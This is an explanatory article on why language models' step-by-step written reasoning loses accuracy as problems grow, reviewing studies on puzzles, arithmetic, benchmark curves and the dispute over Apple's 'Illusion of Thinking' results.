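# Why language models' step-by-step reasoning in words gets worse as problems grow

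## What reasoning in words involves, and how a problem grows

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can write out its working before it answers a puzzle, a planning problem or a long sum, and this usually improves the answer. But many experiments have found that when a problem grows but its rules stay the same (more disks, more numbers, more clues), the share of correct answers falls, sometimes from nearly all to none. Researchers have proposed several causes, and they disagree about how much each one matters and how much of the decline comes from the tests rather than the models.

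Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model writes one token at a time and adds it to the text from which it computes the next. The context window is the most text a model can refer to at once, including its own output. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a trace is the full text of one such chain. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces before answering, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

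The output budget is the largest number of tokens a model may write for one problem, including the trace. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for its newest models and a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per request. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and the same output limit. OpenAI says in its guide for programmers that a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens to reason about a single problem, and warns that it can run out of tokens before it produces any visible answer.

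### The trace as working memory

Writing helps because it lets the network's early layers use results from its later ones. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers to produce each token. In the standard design, each layer can use results from the layers below it, but a result computed near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a measure of this limit, the length of the longest computation that a network can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as written text. Any longer sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Before there were reasoning models, *Galactica* (2022), a paper on a language model for science, described the output text as "an external working memory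 to read from and write to".

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested the comparison with memory directly. They trained a small model on long multiplication and on finding the best path through a grid of numbers. Without a trace, the model began to struggle at three digits times three digits, but with one it was almost always right. Accuracy held up when they removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training traces, leaving only the intermediate results. Finally, they altered single values in the middle of a trace. When they changed a carried 2 to a 4 in 8493 × 7, the model went on to write 59471 instead of the correct 59451, as if someone had overwritten a variable in a running program. The change did not always affect the result. When the model multiplied by 1, it tended to copy the number across and ignore the altered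 carry. This is one small model on two tasks, but it is good evidence that a model can use the values in a trace to compute its answer.

A strong model can skip steps that a weaker one has to write down. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no chain of thought at all, succeeds half the time on tasks that probably take people 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same evaluators had given a median prediction that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. But if a problem keeps growing, it eventually requires more dependent steps than the model's layers can handle. The model then has to write down each intermediate result it will need later, find it again among everything else it has written, and read it correctly.

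### Three people, three chairs

A small seating puzzle shows what such a trace contains. Ann, Bob and Cy take chairs 1 to 3, numbered from the left. Ann sits somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy sits neither first nor last. The puzzle is a tightened version of a toy example in Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, where the rules keep Cy out of chair 1 only and so leave two solutions. A model might write:

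> Try Ann in chair 1. Bob could go in chair 2, which is to the right of Ann. Then Cy gets chair 3. But Cy can't be last, so Bob isn't in chair 2. Go back to Ann in 1, with 2 and 3 free. Put Bob in 3, which is still to the right of Ann. Cy gets chair 2, which is neither first nor last. The answer is Ann in 1, Cy in 2 and Bob in 3.

The state is the set of facts that the model must keep current while it works: who has a chair, which chairs are free, and which choices it has already tried. Iteration is repeating the same kind of step over many items, in this case placing a person and checking the rules. Backtracking happens once, at "Go back", when the model abandons a choice that failed, restores the earlier state (Ann seated, two chairs free, Bob in chair 2 ruled out) and tries another. A conventional program would overwrite Bob's old position, but the trace still contains "Bob could go in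 chair 2" a few words before the sentence that replaces it, and the model has to use the later statement.

Execution means carrying out known steps, while planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. The seating puzzle shows how much good planning can reduce the number of steps to execute. Cy can only sit in the middle, so a model that starts with him then seats Ann and Bob on either side in the only order allowed, and never backtracks.

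Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that people often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. To isolate execution, they gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers and told them which words to look up. The models only had to find each value and add it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the list of words supplied the plan, so any mistake had to come from execution. In most problems, planning and execution are harder to separate. In a search, for example, each choice depends on the current state, so a model that misremembers which chairs are free will make what looks like a bad decision but is actually a mistake in tracking the state.

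Three people can sit in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Six people can sit in 720, and ten in 3,628,800. A program that tries them all stays the same length:

```
for each order of the people:
    if the order satisfies every rule:
        print the order
```

Only the names, the rules and the running time change. A model that writes out its search uses tokens for every order it considers. If each order takes 20 tokens, which is a guess, writing out every order of six people would take 14,400 tokens, well within a budget of 128,000. Ten people would take over 72 million.

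A sensible search doesn't try every order, because one broken rule can eliminate thousands of arrangements at once. The written search can therefore grow more slowly than the number of candidates. Amonkar and colleagues asked reasoning models to write a program to do the searching for each problem, but the models mostly searched in their traces anyway. On logic grid puzzles, this written search averaged 532 tokens for the smallest third of the puzzles and 4,148 for the largest third. On calendar scheduling and a block-stacking task, it did not increase with problem size.

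### Four kinds of size

When a study describes one problem as larger or more complex than another, it may mean the length of the input, the number of steps in a solution, the size of the search space (all the candidate answers the rules allow), or the amount of state to track. These quantities often rise together, and it is easy to measure one and draw a conclusion about another. Three standard test problems show how differently they can grow.

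| Problem | Length of input | Number of steps | Search space | State to track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing *n* numbers | Grows with *n* | *n* − 1 additions | A single path, with nothing to choose | A running total and a place in the list |
| Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks | Almost constant | At least 2^*N* − 1 moves | A single path for a model that knows the procedure | The positions of *N* disks and a place in the procedure |
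| Logic grid with *N* houses and *M* attributes | Grows with the clues | Depends on the order of deductions | (*N*!)^*M* assignments | Values placed, values ruled out, assumptions under test |

As a list of numbers to be added gets longer, the input and the number of steps grow together, but the state hardly grows, because the running total only occasionally gains a digit. That makes addition a fairly pure test of iteration.

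Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the *N* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, but barely lengthens the description of the puzzle. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

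Researchers disagree about whether Tower of Hanoi has a large search space. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) measure a puzzle's complexity by the number of moves in its solution, and treat the search space of the eight-disk tower as vast. Lawsen (2025) replies in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the known procedure determines every move, leaving only one branch to follow. Lawsen's count fits a model that knows the procedure, but a model that has to find the moves by trial faces the larger search space.

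The choice affects how one reads the Apple results. Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, but this pattern did not hold across puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Hanoi problems that needed about 100 moves, yet consistently failed at River Crossing problems that needed only about ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had met few large River Crossing puzzles in training. Lawsen points to the number of options at each move, which can make a short plan harder to find than a long one. Both explanations fit the results, and under either one, the number of moves is a poor way to compare different puzzles.

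A logic grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on, and gives clues such as "the person who likes milk is not in the second house". Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, built 1,000 of these puzzles, ranging from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. The values of each attribute can be assigned to *N* houses in *N*! ways, and the attributes vary independently before the clues are applied, so a puzzle with *M* attributes has (*N*!)^*M* candidate solutions. Three houses with four attributes and four houses with three attributes both make a grid of twelve cells, but the first has 6^4 = 1,296 candidates and the second has 24^3 = 13,824. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, extended the collection to eight houses with ten attributes, which have about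 10^46 candidates.

That figure counts candidates before any clues are applied, and good clues can make an enormous grid easy. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran each puzzle through Z3, a conventional program that searches for an answer satisfying formal constraints, and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. Puzzles with a count of zero can typically be solved by straightforward deduction. The amount of guessing and backtracking a puzzle requires is more useful for explaining why written reasoning fails than the number of cells or candidates.

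Input length can also be a misleading guide to how many tokens of reasoning a problem needs. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, model a transformer as a device that can carry only a fixed amount of information from the earlier text into each new token. If a trace is too short, it can be identical for two inputs with different answers, and the model must then get one of them wrong. From this they prove that deciding whether a string of *n* binary digits has more ones than zeros takes a number of tokens at least proportional to *n*. But when the task is to follow a chain of references through a list (entry 5 points to entry 12, entry 12 to entry 3), the number of tokens needed grows with the length of the chain, not the length of the list. They also note that the hardest search problems, called NP-hard, have no traces of polynomial length (growing no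 faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Logic grid puzzles in their general form are NP-hard.

### Decline and ceiling

Accuracy can fall more slowly in larger models as problems grow, so a falling curve does not by itself show a limit on what language models can do. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models from one family addition problems of up to 500 numbers. Each model's accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list, but the scale of the decline ranged from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest.

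Theory does not set a fixed limit either, at least when the text can be any length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of mathematical results, covers proofs that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a computer, by writing the machine's state and memory contents into the trace as it goes. These proofs show that suitable networks exist, but not that training produces one or that a trained network will carry out ten thousand steps without a mistake.

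Explaining why accuracy falls therefore means finding what goes wrong when a given model moves from a problem it solves reliably to a larger one with the same rules. The model's training is fixed, its output budget is finite, and it has no outside tools.

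## How accuracy falls as problems get larger

Laber and colleagues measured this decline on four separate tasks: adding a list of numbers, deciding whether a string of brackets nests properly, deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even or odd number of ones (its parity), and picking out the entry at a given position in a list (the index task). Each task has a short, well-known procedure, and its size is the length *n* of the list or string. The researchers set *n* to 2, 10 and every multiple of 50 up to 500. They generated 100 random instances at each size and gave them to five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which the company DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The five models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

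### An exponential fall on single tasks

To each model's results they fitted this curve:

```
p(n) = p_inf + (p_0 - p_inf) × exp(-n / v)
```

Here p(n) is the chance of a correct answer at size n. It falls from p_0, the chance on an imaginary problem of size zero, towards p_inf, the chance that remains however long the problem gets. The scale v sets how fast it falls. Each time n grows by v, the gap between p(n) and p_inf shrinks to about 37% of its previous size. For addition, the scale was 26.4 for the smallest model, 67, 131 and 212 for the three middle models, and 363.5 for the largest.

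Laber and colleagues do not report p_0 and p_inf for addition, but 1 and 0 are reasonable guesses, since a very short list is easy and a random guess at the sum of 500 numbers would almost never be right. With these values, the formula gives the largest model an accuracy of exp(−100/363.5), or 76%, on lists of 100 numbers and 25% on lists of 500. It gives the smallest model 2% on lists of 100.

The scale for addition grew roughly as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69, with a 95% credible interval of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the scale by about 1.6, and doubling the scale takes about 2.7 times the parameters. If the trend continued, a model with 140 billion parameters would have a scale near 585 and would get 43% of the 500-number lists right. The larger models' correct answers were about as long as those of the smaller models.

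Results on the other tasks are less regular. On the index task, the 14-billion-parameter model had a scale of 615 and the 32-billion-parameter model only 287. Brackets and parity have two possible answers, so a model that guesses is right half the time, but the smaller models often gave no answer at all. The researchers got a better fit on these two tasks when they let the floor differ between models. The exponent then dropped to 0.07 for brackets and 0.25 for parity, and both credible intervals included zero. Much of the larger models' advantage on brackets may therefore come from giving an answer at all, rather than from following the nesting further.

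The researchers also cut off any output that reached 75,000 tokens and marked it wrong, so the curves mix wrong answers with unfinished ones. An exponential curve describes the addition data well, and it is the curve to expect if every extra number brings the same small risk of a mistake. But the researchers compared versions of the exponential only with each other, so another shape might fit just as well.

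### A slower fall across many tasks

Accuracy falls much more gradually over a mixed collection of problems. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses programming exercises from the website LeetCode. The model receives an exercise and one input, and has to work out the answer step by step instead of writing code.

To estimate how many steps an input requires, the researchers ran a correct program on it and counted the lines of code that the computer executed. A three-line block inside a loop that runs ten times counts as 30 lines. Level 1 covers inputs that take 100 to 10,000 lines, Level 2 goes up to 100,000 and Level 3 up to a million. The inputs themselves stay fairly short, with a median of 2,702 tokens even at Level 3. Ding and colleagues tested 14 models, including these four:

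| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines executed | 1,197 | 30,683 | 183,628 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.1% | 29.1% | 17.6% |
| o1 | 62.8% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

Accuracy fell in nearly a straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of the number of lines. The straight line accounts for 96% of the variation for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a log-linear decline, each tenfold increase in the number of lines lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Based on the medians in the table, GPT-5 lost roughly 26 points per tenfold increase, both from Level 1 to Level 2 and from Level 2 to Level 3. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 26 and then 15, so its decline slowed as accuracy got low. The straight line can only describe a middle range, since GPT-5's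 would reach zero accuracy at a little over two million lines.

A single exponential does not fit these scores. GPT-5 got 84.2% at 1,197 lines. If its accuracy fell exponentially from 100% toward zero through that point, the decay scale would be about 7,000 lines, and GPT-5 would get about 1% at Level 2 instead of the 48.3% it actually got.

However, the line count measures the reference program's work, and a model may find a shorter method. Ding and colleagues estimate that working through one line takes at least ten tokens, so a Level 3 problem would take a million or more. That is far over the output limit of even the newest models, so when GPT-5 solves a Level 3 problem, it must be using a shorter method or guessing. Its Level 3 score therefore partly reflects how often shorter methods exist.

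To remove problems with easy shortcuts, the researchers generated five Level 3 inputs for each problem and dropped the problem if GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered all five correctly. This also removed the problems that these two models handle best, so both would score higher on an unfiltered collection. Some of the decline between levels may come from longer inputs rather than extra steps. The median input grows from 66 tokens at Level 1 to 680 at Level 2 and 2,702 at Level 3, and accuracy fell sharply once inputs passed about 100 tokens.

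For comparison, seven computer science students tried 20 Level 1 problems. They could look up methods and use computational tools, but could not run code that solved the whole problem. They averaged 75%, slightly below GPT-5, and took four minutes per problem. If their problems were typical of the level, following every step in that time would have meant tracing about five executed lines a second, so the students must have taken shortcuts too.

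### How exponential declines can average out to a straight line

The two shapes may be compatible, because an average of many exponential declines can look log-linear. Consider five invented tasks on which accuracy falls exponentially from 100% to zero, with scales of 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 lines:

| Lines | Scale 100 | Scale 1,000 | Scale 10,000 | Scale 100,000 | Scale 1,000,000 | Average |
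|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 90% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 7% |

Each tenfold increase all but wipes out one more task, so the average drops by about 20 points at a time until the tasks run out. The same holds for a larger collection. If the scales are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis between *a* and *b*, the average accuracy at a size *n* well inside that range is approximately

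```
(ln(b / n) - 0.58) / ln(b / a)
```

which is a straight line in the logarithm of *n*.

This calculation uses invented numbers, and Ding and colleagues do not propose it as an explanation. But their benchmark has more than 300 different problems at each level, and accuracy probably falls at different rates on them. Even on the four simple tasks that Laber and colleagues used, the fitted scales ranged from 26 to nearly 700, depending on the task and the model.

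One of Ding and colleagues' results is harder to fit to this explanation. On a single lookup problem where they varied only the length of the list, the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ also fell in line with the logarithm of the length. Lists of the same length may differ enough in difficulty to produce the same averaging effect, but that is a guess. Fitting a separate curve to each LeetCode problem would be a better test.

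### Sudden collapses

Some researchers, including Shojaee and colleagues in Apple's puzzle study, describe the decline as a collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern across nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They gave six reasoning models puzzles at five or six levels of difficulty. A program checked each answer and accepted only fully valid solutions.

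The average pass rate fell with each level, most steeply between the third and the fourth. In the water jug puzzle, for example, where the solver has to measure out an exact amount using two jugs, all six models passed the first three levels, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth, and none passed the fifth. Results also differed widely between models. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and was still solving logical satisfiability problems at the sixth level, while most of the others began to fail them at the third. Sudoku was an exception to the pattern, because nearly every model failed it from the first level.

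These results show that models stop succeeding, but they are weak evidence that the decline is sudden. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point, even a gradual one. Their levels rank difficulty without measuring it, so the step from Level 3 to Level 4 may be a bigger increase than the one before it. They do not state how many puzzles each level contains, and their overview chart gives only one outcome for each model, puzzle and level, so it can't show a gradual decline from success to failure.

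The choice of unit can also make a smooth decline look like a cliff. Suppose that a model's accuracy on Tower of Hanoi falls exponentially with the number of moves, with a scale of 1,000 moves. Accuracy would then go like this as disks are added:

| Disks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

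This model is no more likely to make an error on the thousandth move than on the tenth, but its accuracy seems to drop suddenly at around ten disks when plotted against the number of disks. To show a real collapse, a study would need to test many instances at closely spaced sizes, measure size in something like moves, and find that accuracy falls faster than a smooth curve predicts.

### Large problems and hard problems

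A larger problem is not always harder. Satisfiability problems are the standard example. The task is to find true or false values for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might require that A is true or B is false or C is true. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* candidate answers, regardless of the number of clauses. With few clauses, many candidates work, and with very many, contradictions tend to appear quickly. Utsho and colleagues note that random problems with three terms per clause are hardest in between, at about 4.26 clauses per variable. One problem with 50 variables can therefore be trivial and another very difficult. For logic grids, Lin and colleagues also distinguish difficulty from size, by counting how often the Z3 solver backtracks.

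Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated size from difficulty more directly in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*. They gave models a list of statements such as "a1 equals a2" and "a2 equals a7", then asked whether two given variables were equal. They varied the number of variables, up to 144 in the main tests, and separately varied the probability that a statement linked any given pair. For each number of variables, they reported the highest error rate across the probabilities tested.

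The worst error rate generally rose with the number of variables, but much more for some models than others. At 144 variables it was over 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, about 3.4% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and about 1% for GPT-5 mini and for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on. An error rate of 90% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, probably because DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning tends to answer no unless it finds a direct statement. It was wrong about 4% of the time when the list linked the two variables directly, 58% when the shortest chain had two links, and about 85% when the chain had three.

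With the number of variables fixed at 144, accuracy depended heavily on how many statements linked them. With very few statements, the variables form small groups, so any chain between two of them is short, and with a great many, nearly every pair has a short chain. The longest chains occur in between, towards the sparse end, in a region that begins at about 72 statements. DeepSeek-R1 made most of its errors there. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning had its worst results near a second threshold, at about 358 statements, where the last separate groups join up. The length of the chain affected DeepSeek-R1's accuracy more than the amount of text did, so it had more trouble with some short lists than with lists several times as long.

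DeepSeek-R1's error rate also grew faster with the length of the chain than it would if each link carried the same risk of error. It rose from about 0.04% for chains of three links to 0.78% for chains of seven, roughly a twentyfold increase, whereas a fixed risk per link would have little more than doubled it. Long chains mostly occur in sparse networks, though, which may be harder for other reasons too, such as the number of dead ends.

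Problems can also be graded by the kind of memory they require. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages (sets of strings that follow exact rules) by the machine needed to recognise them. The simplest class needs only a fixed amount of memory. The next needs a stack, where the last item stored is the first one out. The third needs a tape limited by the length of the input, and the fourth needs an unlimited tape. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 115 tasks written to cover all four classes. In one task, the model reads the rules of a machine that recognises palindromes, runs it on the string "abba", and reports the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks of each kind left on the tape. An answer counts only if every part is right. OpenAI's o3 scored highest,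 with 27.8%.

Dong and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that accuracy falls strictly from one class to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 fits reasonably well, with 33.3% on the simplest class and 7.1% on the class with a limited tape, but GPT-5 does not. It scored lowest, at 6.9%, on the easier kind of stack problem, and got 21.7% on the class that needs an unlimited tape. Each class has between 15 and 29 tasks, so a single task can move a score by several points. Input length was a more consistent guide, since every model's accuracy fell as inputs got longer, although the researchers did not fit a curve.

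Their repeated trials also suggest that failure on these tasks is often due to chance rather than a fixed limit. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 39.1% at least once when given 32 attempts. The model failed the other 60.9% on all 32 attempts.

### How far newer models have moved the curves

The problem size at which accuracy falls has risen quickly between generations of models. On LongReasonArena, OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 62.8% on problems with a median of 1,197 executed lines. Interpolating between GPT-5's scores suggests that the 2025 model would drop to that accuracy only at about 8,000 lines, roughly seven times as many. At o1's Level 2 score of 32%, the same comparison gives about four times as many lines. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer, at a higher effort setting, had a smaller effect, raising its scores to 86.6%, 49.8% and 33.6%.

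None of the models in these five studies came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries can probably handle larger problems than any described here, but without tests on the same tasks, it is unclear how much larger, or whether their accuracy falls along the same kind of curve.

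## Running out of room, stopping early and faulty tests

A falling accuracy curve doesn't show why a model gets answers wrong. The model may have reasoned badly, but it may also have run out of tokens, stopped before it finished, or been given a puzzle with no solution. Researchers argued over all of these explanations in 2025, after Apple published its puzzle study, and some of the objections to the study turned out to be right.

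### What the Apple study did

Shojaee and colleagues released the study in June 2025 and revised it in November, and a version appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact problem sizes at which they failed are out of date. The dispute is still useful because it shows what a test has to rule out before anyone can attribute a failure to the model's reasoning.

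The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could adjust: Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers face each other across one empty space and have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes at least (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks and may only move the top block of a stack.

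Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator then played through the list of moves. A single illegal move failed the attempt, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. The researchers analysed only responses that followed the requested format.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also compared reasoning models with close relatives that don't write long traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. To make the comparison fair, both models in a pair got the same total number of tokens, so the one that wrote less per attempt got more attempts. Each model's score was the chance that at least one attempt succeeded. On small puzzles, the models without long traces did as well or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles, although the reasoning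 models' scores reached zero at somewhat larger sizes.

Two other results attracted the most attention. The first is that the reasoning models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but then fewer again close to the size at which their accuracy reached zero. They were mostly still far below their token limit when this happened. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

For the second result, the researchers gave the models pseudocode (a program written in plain language) in the prompt for solving Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps even when they know which steps to take. Tower of Hanoi is good evidence for this because the pseudocode determines every move. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker, since the pseudocode there tries each possible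 move and backtracks when one fails, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search.

### How many disks fit in the limit

The models had to give their Hanoi solution as a list of moves such as [3, 0, 2], meaning that disk 3 goes from peg 0 to peg 2. Lawsen, who wrote the best-known reply to the study, counted about 10 tokens per move. A solution for *N* disks therefore takes about 10 × (2^*N* − 1) tokens:

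| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The list fits within the limit for at most 12 disks. Raising the limit changes this very little, because each extra disk doubles the length of the list. The 128,000 output tokens that current models allow would be enough for 13 disks but not 14.

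The reasoning models Apple tested began to fail much earlier than this, at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and in none at nine. The complete list of moves for eight disks would fit within the limit 25 times. A model could write the list for 11 disks in both its trace and its answer and still stay within the limit.

An early draft of Lawsen's reply contained a calculation that matched the collapse much better. Lawsen assumed that a model writes out the whole list again after every move, so that the first list has one move, the second has two, and so on. For *M* moves, that comes to 5 × *M* × (*M* + 1) tokens, which is about 20,000 for six disks and 81,000 for seven. Models would then reach the limit almost exactly where they began to fail. But readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list on large puzzles. Lawsen dropped the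 assumption and accepted in the published version that the collapse comes well before the limit.

The output limit made some tests in the first version of the study impossible, because they used puzzles with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in the revision, so the output limit does not explain the remaining failures.

### The objections and the revised study

Lawsen's fallback explanation is that models choose to stop early. As evidence, the reply cites a response posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Models clearly do this sometimes, but stopping early doesn't put illegal moves in a list, and Apple's simulator found illegal moves long before length became a problem. The first one typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten.

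Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves without a mistake with ten disks, but sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk of error, adding disks would not make the first error come sooner. Either the larger puzzle makes each move harder, or the difference is due to chance, as there were only 25 attempts.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figure for the accuracy and says that there were too few trials for a proper statistical test. The result shows that the models knew the procedure, which fits Apple's finding that pseudocode did not help, since models gain little from being told a method they already know.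 It does not show whether they can carry out the 32,767 moves, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the program is the same for 3 disks as for 15.

The objection to River Crossing was the most serious, and it was correct. In this puzzle, each person has an agent, and nobody may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, a boat for three at most five, and a boat for four any number. Apple used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, so all the puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible, and the models scored zero on them whatever they wrote. Lawsen says that models lost marks for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but offers no examples of a model doing so.

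Shojaee and colleagues now leave out puzzles with six or more pairs. Their stated reason is that these puzzles need a bigger boat, which changes their structure. They say their main finding still holds because most models already failed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings, so neither the output limit nor impossibility can explain those failures.

A smaller problem affected Blocks World, where the original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves but the simulator accepted any valid one. A program can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that followed the instructions would therefore have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was graded on. The revised paper removes this requirement from the prompt but not from the main text's description of the puzzle, and its list of replies to critics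 does not mention the issue.

The revision also examines whether randomness caused the errors. Models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 again at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token. It still failed, and at slightly smaller sizes. It solved no puzzles with eight disks, compared with 18.2% under random choice. In Blocks World, it solved none with four blocks, compared with 44.1%. So random choice of tokens was not the main cause. But a model's most likely next move can also be wrong, and these runs do not test how such errors add up over a long solution.

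### The puzzles again, with the faults removed

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials for each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time. Each request began from the position the previous one had reached, so no reply had to be long. The model still failed consistently once there were about eight disks.

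This is stronger evidence against the output limit than any calculation. It doesn't show that the puzzle is too difficult to understand, though, because dividing the solution into stages leaves the number of moves unchanged. A run succeeds only if every stage does, so a mistake in any of the 255 moves of an eight-disk puzzle can still ruin it. Each request also starts the model partway through the procedure, so it has to work out what to do next from the position of the disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks onwards and often moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

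The results for River Crossing were very different when every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 reasoning model, reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, but had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat that held three. It also had little difficulty with a boat that held two, although most of the models Apple tested failed the three-pair puzzle with a boat that size.

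The puzzle with 100 pairs is easy because it has a simple repeating solution in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across. Nobody leaves their agent, so the safety rule never matters. This takes 98 round trips and a final crossing, or 197 crossings. The answer is probably about as long as the one for eight disks, which the same model could not produce. In Tower of Hanoi, the next move depends on where the disks are, while in this version of River Crossing the model only has to keep track of which pairs have crossed. Models can write out about 200 correct moves when the pattern is simple enough, so the length of the answer cannot be the only problem.

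When boats hold three, there are few valid sequences and no such pattern. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare these cases to the hard region between easy and impossible satisfiability problems. The comparison is reasonable, but it rests on only one model and ten trials per setting.

### Writing less on larger problems

The drop in thinking tokens suggests that models might fail because they stop reasoning too early. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) reports a similar drop on a different puzzle, Tents. The solver places tents next to trees on a grid. No two tents may touch, and the number of tents in each row and column must match the number at its edge. A conventional program can solve the version used in the paper in time proportional to the number of cells. The answer is the completed grid, which takes a few hundred tokens for ten rows and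 ten columns, so models have enough room to write it.

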